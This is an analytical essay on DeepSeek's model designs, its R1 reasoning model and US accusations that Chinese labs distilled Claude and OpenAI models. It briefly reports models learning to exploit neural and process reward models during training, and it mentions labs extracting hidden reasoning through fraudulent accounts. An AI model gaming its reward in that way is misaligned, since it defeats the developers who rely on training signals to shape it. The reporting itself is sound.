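The extra prediction can also speed up text generation. The small added module drafts a second token and the main model checks it, a technique that Google researchers had helped develop. V3 accepts 85% to 90% of the drafted tokens and generates text 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek kept multi-token prediction in V4 but left it out of V4.1-Flash's main pretraining, and now trains a separate drafting module afterwards. Multi-token prediction was evidently not essential to training a good model.

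DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips can in theory multiply twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range, so developers scale each block of numbers to fit, but one unusually large value then squeezes the rest of the block towards zero. To limit this, DeepSeek used much smaller blocks than usual, with a separate scale for every 128 activations (the numbers passing through the network) and every 128 × 128 square of weights.

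DeepSeek also had to work around a weakness in Nvidia's chips, which keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers. In one test, this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek moved the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 additions and kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

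DeepSeek went too far in presenting V3 as the first proof that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. In November 2023, the American start-up Inflection announced that it had trained Inflection-2 partly in 8-bit precision, with about three times V3's compute. Inflection did not publish its method, but DeepSeek explained its own in enough detail for others to use.

### What V3 cost

V3's active parameters and training tokens give

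6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3, is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 11 to 12 times as many as for V3. The ratio is closer to ten if the calculation includes the arithmetic for attention, as Zhao and colleagues' does. Yet V3's base model did better on most of DeepSeek's tests, including MMLU (87.1 to 84.4) and the competition problems in MATH (61.6 to 49.0).

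The famous $5.6 million figure is the number of chip hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours costs $5.576 million. The hours are plausible, since they imply that each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second during pretraining, roughly a third of its maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At the same price, the 30.8 million hours that Meta listed for its model would cost about $62 million.

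*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, though many people took it for the cost of developing V3. The eight trial runs that the report describes for load balancing and multi-token prediction used an estimated 3.6 × 10²³ operations in total, about a tenth of the final run, and DeepSeek must have run many others. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but the analyst Dylan Patel's best guess, reported by ChinaTalk, was that the company had access to about 50,000 of that generation.

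In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even the $5.6 million was unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, nine to 12 months before V3 came out. He also judged V3 to be weaker, which he thought accounted for about another factor of two in cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier, and by his account it was at best on that trend. He did credit DeepSeek with real innovations in the KV cache and in mixtures of experts, but he thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected saving.

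Amodei's argument is hard to check because Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost or compute. He also had an interest in the answer, since he was writing about a competitor and arguing for stricter chip export controls. Llama 3.1 is better documented, and comparing V3 with it makes V3 look more exceptional. A fourfold annual improvement would have cut costs by a factor of 1.8 in the five months between the two models, but V3 needed less than a tenth of the compute and scored higher. Part of the difference is due to Meta's choice of a dense model, which it considered more stable to train. Google, by contrast, had said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, like V3. V3 was therefore far more efficient than Meta's best model, but perhaps not much more so than the closed American ones.

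DeepSeek may still have contributed a lot even if Amodei was right about the trend. Costs fall because researchers keep finding improvements such as latent attention. A company that stays on the trend has either found such improvements itself or learned them from others, and the leading American labs were no longer publishing theirs.

### Sparse attention and V4

Latent attention makes each stored token smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek's next big change was to skip most of these comparisons. It released the first experimental version, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025, according to the list of releases beside its V4 announcement (DeepSeek, 2026).

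DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small, cheap component called an indexer, which gives each earlier position s a score for the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σ_h w_h × max(0, q_h · k_s).

Here q_h is a short query from one of the indexer's heads, k_s is a short key for the earlier position, and w_h is the weight of that head. The model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring positions. The indexer still scores every earlier position, but with far less arithmetic than full attention would need.

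Researchers had worked on sparse attention for years. OpenAI published a version in 2019 and used a similar pattern in GPT-3, and Google later published several designs. OpenAI's version fixed in advance which positions each token could attend to, whereas DeepSeek's indexer learns to choose them based on the text.

V4 also compresses groups of tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its layers alternate between two methods. The first merges every four tokens into one entry and uses the indexer to select entries. In a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro selects 1,024 of 250,000. The second merges every 128 tokens and uses all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for the same text. Both methods also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. At that text length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation for each new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache.

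In V4, all attention heads share the same entries, as in Shazeer's multi-query attention, and each entry serves as both key and value. DeepSeek had therefore dropped the original form of latent attention within two years, though it kept the idea of storing compressed vectors.

V4 also changed how layers pass on their results. In a standard transformer each layer adds its output to a running total. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed hyper-connections, which keep several totals side by side and mix them between layers:

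new X = BX + C × layer(AX),

where X holds the parallel totals and A, B and C are matrices that the model learns. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, since repeated mixing can amplify the numbers. It therefore required B to have no negative entries, and every row and column to add up to 1. Mixing by such a matrix cannot increase the overall size of the numbers, however many layers there are. The technique added 6.7% to the time of the training stage that DeepSeek measured.

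Other parts of V4 came from outside DeepSeek. The American researcher Keller Jordan and others created its main optimiser, Muon, which Moonshot adapted for large models. The first few layers assign tokens to experts by a fixed rule that Meta researchers published in 2021. DeepSeek also cites OpenAI's 2025 work for two small techniques, one that lets an attention head ignore the text almost entirely and one that caps extreme values during training.

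Training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula. That is three times as many as V3 took, but only a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further savings. The model's upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the 20 layers below, an idea that DeepSeek credits to YOCO, a 2024 design from Microsoft and Tsinghua researchers. The model can therefore skip most of the work in its upper half while reading a prompt. Groups of layers also share cached entries, which the model stores as 4-bit numbers. The long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about 80 times less than V3's and 437 times less than that of DeepSeek's first general model.

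These savings matter most for agents, which repeatedly reread long records of their own work. DeepSeek (2026) announced in *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that the new model beat the much larger V4-Pro in tests by several parties and would replace it until a new Pro version was ready. For post-training, DeepSeek reported "no algorithmic innovation" and attributed its progress to better data and more training tasks.

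### Who adopted DeepSeek's ideas

Moonshot built its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 with latent attention and a layout close to V3's. The French company Mistral did much the same with Mistral Large 3 that December, and Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 in February 2026. In the United States, Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied V2's training setup to his own models, according to the introduction to Liang's 2024 interview.

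Other labs were more selective. Alibaba used many small experts in Qwen3 but dropped the shared ones. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, has a shared expert, but Meta could have taken the idea from Microsoft's earlier work. OpenAI kept grouped-query attention in the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The October 2026 paper on mixture-of-experts training still calls the balancing penalty a standard remedy, although it also describes DeepSeek's bias. Outsiders cannot tell what the closed American models use, so this record probably understates DeepSeek's influence and may also omit cases where an American lab had the same idea first.

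### How original was the work?

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, thinks DeepSeek followed the same broad path as everyone else and mainly cut costs and improved the engineering. He was talking about R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, in the interview that Geopolitechs translated. He contrasted R1 with GPT, which had replaced the whole earlier approach to language. Zhang runs a rival company, but Liang was about as modest about DeepSeek's work when he called V2 "quite ordinary" among the many innovations that appear in the United States every day.

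Zhang is right by his own standard. Every DeepSeek model up to V4.1-Flash is a transformer that learns mainly by predicting text, and none of DeepSeek's techniques created a new way of training models. But that standard is so high that Google's grouped-query attention and Meta's Llama would not meet it either.

Latent attention has the strongest claim to originality. Compressing data into a shorter vector is an old mathematical idea, and Google had already shown two ways for heads to share keys and values. But DeepSeek's combination, including the separate key for position, had no close public precedent, and strong labs at two other companies then built models around it. An unnamed researcher exaggerated in telling Liang's interviewer that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention, as Google's two methods show, but the project was still risky for a small company.

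DeepSeek's versions of mixture-of-experts and sparse attention substantially improve on known designs. Its multi-token prediction is a variation on Meta's work, and its 8-bit training is excellent engineering built on research by Nvidia, Microsoft and others. DeepSeek also combined all of these in working models and published the results, which makes its contribution larger than any single technique.

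Little of this depended on OpenAI or Anthropic. The main precedents came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance, so they would still exist in the Google-and-Meta baseline. The clearest exceptions are in how DeepSeek trained V3 to work as an assistant. It used Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, and had V3 vote on its own outputs. It also trained V3 on answers from an early version of R1. How much R1 drew on OpenAI's work is a separate question.

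### Did chip shortages cause these inventions?

Liang told his interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. He also wanted new designs to make the most of limited resources. These remarks suggest, but do not prove, that American export controls produced DeepSeek's efficiency.

US export rules probably prompted some of V3's engineering. To comply with them, Nvidia made the H800 for China with slower connections between chips. V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and moving data between them would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to no more than four servers, devoted 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication, and wrote a schedule that moved data for one batch while calculating another. A lab with faster connections would have had less reason to do this. V4 no longer has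 the four-server limit, because DeepSeek redesigned how it divides the work.

The export controls explain the other inventions less well. Nvidia's unrestricted chips of the same generation also lose precision when they add 8-bit products. Any company with many users wants a smaller KV cache, and Google was already trying to shrink it in 2019, when it had no shortage of chips. Latent attention grew out of a young researcher's review of earlier designs.

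Other Chinese labs faced the same controls, and many responded by using Llama's design. DeepSeek differed in having a founder who wanted original research and a hedge fund that could pay for it without demanding a product. The shortage made efficiency more valuable to DeepSeek than to Meta, which could train a dense model with more than ten times the compute. The shortage probably had more influence on which problems DeepSeek worked on, and how urgently, than on whether the company would invent anything.

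## Did DeepSeek need OpenAI's o1 to build a reasoning model?

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model that works through problems step by step. It far outperformed earlier models in mathematics and programming. OpenAI published o1's scores but not its method. Ten weeks later DeepSeek put a comparable model online, and in January 2025 it released the full version, R1, and explained how it had built the model. This is a good test of the demonstration effect, because DeepSeek had published one of R1's main ingredients seven months before o1 appeared.

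| Date | Release | What the developer made public |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | The GRPO training method, tested on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Scores, two performance curves and a few samples of reasoning |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | Scores and the model's visible reasoning, but no technical report |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Weights and a detailed report |
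| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | A detailed report, but no weights |

According to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Boris Power, who led applied research at OpenAI, thought the release of o1 was more like GPT-3's than ChatGPT's because it introduced a new paradigm rather than a product for everyone. DeepSeek was better prepared for o1 than Chinese labs had been for GPT-3 because it had developed part of the method itself.

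### How GRPO works

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, as a cheaper form of OpenAI's PPO. PPO reinforces answers that turn out better than expected, so it needs an estimate of what to expect. This comes from a critic, a second neural network that is typically as large as the model in training. GRPO drops the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the whole group:

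advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first and last answers are right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Training then makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely.

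If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +1.7 and the others' about −0.6, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards such groups during training.

GRPO adjusts the model to maximise

average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift,

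where A is an answer's advantage and ρ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, training gains nothing extra by making a good answer more than 20% likelier in one round, which helps to prevent sudden changes. The drift term measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for moving.

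Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a small model they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K's school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH test. But DeepSeekMath was not a reasoning model like o1. Its developers limited answers to 1,024 tokens during this training and scored them with a neural reward model. They also concluded that the training mostly helped the model settle on right answers it could already produce in some attempts. That gave them little reason to expect a much larger run to transform its abilities.

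GRPO has since become popular, but it was probably not essential. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the later model, compares it with PPO on MATH problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting and almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO mainly saved memory and effort, so DeepSeek's claim to have developed a reasoning model independently can't rest on the algorithm alone.

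### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to make better use of its chain of thought, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer. Two graphs showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, rose steadily with more computation, both during reinforcement learning and when answering. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

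The graphs were probably more useful to rivals than the scores. Their steady rise suggested that more computation would bring further gains, whereas a high score alone might have come from a trick that could not be extended. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so rivals could not tell how much more computation they would need. In 2025 it published a version with numbers, which showed that o1 needed about 100 times as much computation per answer to raise its score from roughly 20% to 80%.

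OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems and o1's size. It published a few of o1-preview's chains of thought but gave users only summaries of the rest. Its reasons included competitive advantage and safety. It wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving the reasoning unaltered. It did not want to show users that unaltered reasoning.

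On the day of the release, the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei wrote that he could not "spill the secret" of how a smaller version did so well on AIME, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had trained the model. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses four hypotheses and favours a simple explanation, in which reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought without any explicit search algorithm.

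### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek's team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3's base model without showing it any worked solutions. The team used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer. A program rewarded it for using the tags properly and for giving a correct final answer or writing code that passed a set of tests. The team avoided neural reward models because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes during a long training run instead of solving the problems.

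R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

Those figures come from the January 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, and the press release from Nature Asia gives R1-Zero's accuracy as 77.9%. R1's accuracy is 79.8% in both versions. By *Nature*'s figures, R1's additional training raised accuracy on AIME by only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 in the preprint. The preprint's other results show that the extra training mattered more for programming.

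| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 79.8% | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 97.3% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 1,843 | 2,061 |

DeepSeek took its scores for the December version of o1 from official reports because the model was hard to use from mainland China. R1 and o1 scored about the same in mathematics, and o1 scored higher in science.

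R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, the team went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on several thousand readable examples of long reasoning. Many were R1-Zero's own answers, edited by people and V3. The team then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

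The team also described two approaches it had tried and dropped. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of just the result. But it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, or to tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scorer. OpenAI had promoted this approach in published research in 2023, partly because it could make models safer. DeepSeek rejected it, whereas Alibaba had copied OpenAI's method of preference training.

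The other approach was tree search, which DeepMind had used in AlphaGo. The program explores many possible continuations and uses a second network to estimate which are promising. A language model has far more possible continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough second network. When the team limited the search to make it manageable, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

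### Did DeepSeek discover the method independently?

Mark Chen, a leader of OpenAI's research, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how o1 worked, and he wrote this in the same week that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. But he was describing only part of the method, and he may not have known why DeepSeek decided to invest in it.

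DeepSeek's earlier work supports Chen's account. In August 2024, a month before o1 came out, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a theorem-proving model trained with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether a program accepted the proof. R1-Zero's reward for correct answers was a small extension of this method. DeepSeek's failed experiments with process rewards and tree search also suggest that it did not know how o1 was trained, since it would have had less reason to try them if it had known.

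Moonshot arrived at much the same solution. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a model that scored 77.5% on AIME without tree search, process rewards or a critic. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot compared each answer's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. The two companies released their models on the same day, so neither could have taken the method from the other's report. But Moonshot could study the reasoning that DeepSeek's preview had displayed since November. Both companies had also read OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned reinforcement learning on chains of thought but not tree search, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent discoveries would be.

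Other labs have since shown that the method works without OpenAI's models. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, cites their replications as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance. He cannot rule out that R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs, but he thinks DeepSeek's method probably did not need them.

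### What o1 probably changed

In its R1 report, DeepSeek credited OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and acknowledged that no earlier method had matched their general reasoning. DeepSeek had also advertised its November preview as performing at o1-preview's level, with its own graph showing that accuracy rose as the model reasoned for longer.

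The clearest gap in DeepSeek's published work had been the length of its models' answers. Shao and colleagues had capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while R1 was allowed up to 32,768 in tests. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe R1-Zero as GRPO "scaled up". OpenAI's graphs had shown that this kind of scaling was worth the expense, which is harder to learn from small experiments than how to score an answer.

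The ten-week gap between o1 and DeepSeek's preview fits this account but does not prove it. Reinforcement learning can be much quicker than pretraining. According to DeepSeek, training R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 chips. A team that already had GRPO and a suitable base model could have seen o1, changed its plans and built the preview in ten weeks. It could equally have started before o1 and hurried to finish.

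The evidence about Moonshot is more direct. Flood Sung, a researcher who worked on Kimi k1.5, wrote after its release that o1 had made him reflect on a missed opportunity. More than a year earlier, a Moonshot co-founder had found that long chains of thought greatly helped a small model with arithmetic. The company gave the idea too little attention, mainly because long answers were expensive, and concentrated on helping models read long texts. So at least one Chinese lab had early evidence that long reasoning helped, but did not pursue it seriously until OpenAI showed what it could do.

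Another possible reason DeepSeek did not build R1 sooner is that it lacked a good enough base model. Its team tried the R1-Zero method on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 training steps, that model scored 47.0% on AIME, far below R1-Zero. R1 came out 25 days after V3, its base model. The wait for V3 may explain R1's release date better than o1 does, but it does not explain the November preview, for which DeepSeek used a smaller model.

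DeepSeek could also have heard rumours about o1 before OpenAI released it. Interconnects traces the first leak about the project, then called Q*, to November 2023, three months before *DeepSeekMath* came out. But the leak contained few details, and Shao and colleagues had probably begun gathering the 120 billion tokens of mathematical text they used by then.

DeepSeek would probably have found a workable method and built a reasoning model without o1. It had the algorithm, the automatic rewards and, by the end of 2024, a strong base model. But o1 gave it a reason to let models reason at length and to commit to a large training run, which probably saved it several months or more. DeepSeek therefore invented much of the technique independently but followed OpenAI in scaling it up.

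### Would Google have shown the way instead?

Google had been working on most of the same ideas for longer than DeepSeek. In January 2022 its researchers, including Jason Wei, showed that large models solve more problems if prompted with examples of step-by-step reasoning. Two months later, *STaR*, a paper from Stanford and Google, described a way to train a model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and its developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to right answers. For problems it got wrong, they give it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Then they repeat the process with the improved model. GPT-2 was too weak to learn even arithmetic this way.

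*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a December survey, describes a follow-up, also from Google, in which models improved without any supervised data. The researchers used agreement between a model's answers as a substitute for knowing which was right. A year later, *Beyond Human Data* (2023) reported significant gains at Google DeepMind from training models on their own solutions to mathematics and programming problems, filtered by an automatic reward. This was close to R1-Zero's training, but with two important differences. The models learned only from their successes, and they could begin to overfit, so researchers had to limit the training.

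Google DeepMind also had AlphaGo to build on. Sequoia Capital's introduction to a podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, calls combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which did this for formal mathematics and helped achieve a silver-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The following month, its researchers and colleagues at Berkeley found that on problems a model could already sometimes solve, extra computation while answering could let it outperform a model 14 times larger. A week after o1's release, Google DeepMind published a method that uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, work it must have started before o1 came out.

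So Google would probably have built a reasoning model without OpenAI, but although it had most of the ideas by the end of 2023, it had not yet combined them in a general product. Its first public reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out on 19 December 2024, three months after o1 and a month after DeepSeek's preview. Google may have needed a push as well. AlphaGo's success could have held it back by making tree search look more promising for language than it was.

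OpenAI had also hired researchers from companies with more computing power than DeepSeek had. Wei came from Google in 2023, and Noam Brown, one of o1's leading researchers, came from Meta the same year. Without OpenAI, both might have continued this research at their old companies. A reasoning model would then probably have arrived months later than o1 did, rather than years, and DeepSeek would have had a fair chance of being first.

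## How much did Chinese labs gain by training on American models' outputs?

OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, since rivals could have trained models on it. American companies and officials now accuse Chinese labs of training on American models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic argues that Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on this. The evidence that Chinese labs collected the outputs is much stronger than the evidence that the outputs greatly improved their models.

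### What a student model learns from answers

In distillation, a stronger teacher model supplies training data for a student. A lab that distils its own model can show the student the teacher's full predictions. Where the next word could be "good" or "great", the teacher might give them probabilities of 45% and 40%, and a tiny probability to each of the other 150,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. The student then learns that both words fit. A lab that can only read a closed model's answers sees the one word the teacher chose. It trains the student to minimise

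loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives it. Pretraining uses essentially the same formula, but on text written mostly by people.

Training on another model's answers is a good way to teach behaviour, such as how to break up a problem, when to check a step and which tool to use next. A base model's pretraining text usually includes examples of all of these, mixed in with worse ways of working, so a few good answers can teach it which to prefer. Teaching knowledge this way is slow, because 10,000 answers about contract law teach a model only the law they contain and nothing about other subjects.

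Distillation therefore helps post-training more than pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens on almost every subject. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that much text from a closed model would cost $330 million, while a million 2,000-token answers for post-training would cost $20,000.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers, which provides a reward for reinforcement learning when no program can check them. It can also write new problems for the student to train on. American companies generally count these uses as distillation too.

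### The accusations and the replies

The accusations began in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence of distillation, and that Microsoft had noticed accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models the previous autumn. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which by then contained a lot of AI-written text. Such text could also explain why V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT soon after its release.

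OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to a US House committee. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also quotes OpenAI's claim in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

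Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning, had Claude grade answers, and asked it for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

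Anthropic said it had identified the labs from network addresses and details attached to the requests, sometimes with help from other companies. It said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips. It argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

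The reaction to Anthropic's complaint was often unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but it doesn't show how much the Chinese labs gained.

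The US government then made the same accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in a memo (ASIS International, *Distillation AI Systems*). In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

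China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run *Global Times*, add that the American agencies gave no evidence.

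### The dispute over Kimi K3

Most of these accusations concern companies, but in July 2026 Kratsios made one about a particular model. A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time to do this.

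Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, rejected the claim that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs. He wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must therefore have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, which he called "Guinness World Record stuff". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports his joke and objections from other AI experts, some of whom called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment.

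If Xian's dates are right, Moonshot had at most two weeks to train K3 on Fable's answers. That is far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, but it could be enough for post-training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in just over eight days, and post-training took only 0.2% of V3's chip hours. However, Moonshot would also have had to collect and filter the answers and test the result within those two weeks, so Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to the version of K3 that Moonshot launched.

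An older Claude model is a more plausible teacher. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and said they targeted Anthropic's Opus models. It mentions only one Chinese lab trying to distil Fable, Zhipu, which gave up. So Kratsios may have been right that Moonshot was distilling Claude but wrong about which model. Moonshot could have used the May and June exchanges to train K3, although Anthropic did not say that it had.

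Moonshot may have used some of the 23 million exchanges only to answer customers, not to train its models. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation, saying that people working for Moonshot were behind the core of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began on 1 July and which OpenAI stopped on 28 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for naming Moonshot. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts on 24 and 25 July. K3 was already out by then, so those prompts could have helped only a later Kimi model.

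### How much data the labs collected

An exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming session, and Anthropic has not given an average length. If it is 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges reported in February come to

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens,

about 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Even if the average were ten times longer, the total would be only about 1%.

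Anthropic's September figures are much larger. They cover different periods, so they do not show which lab was collecting fastest.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure | September tokens, at 2,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July | 302 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 46 billion |
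| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 24 billion |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 0.8 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | – |

Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would still be less than 1% of a pretraining set the size of V4-Pro's, so Claude's answers added very little general knowledge to what these labs already had.

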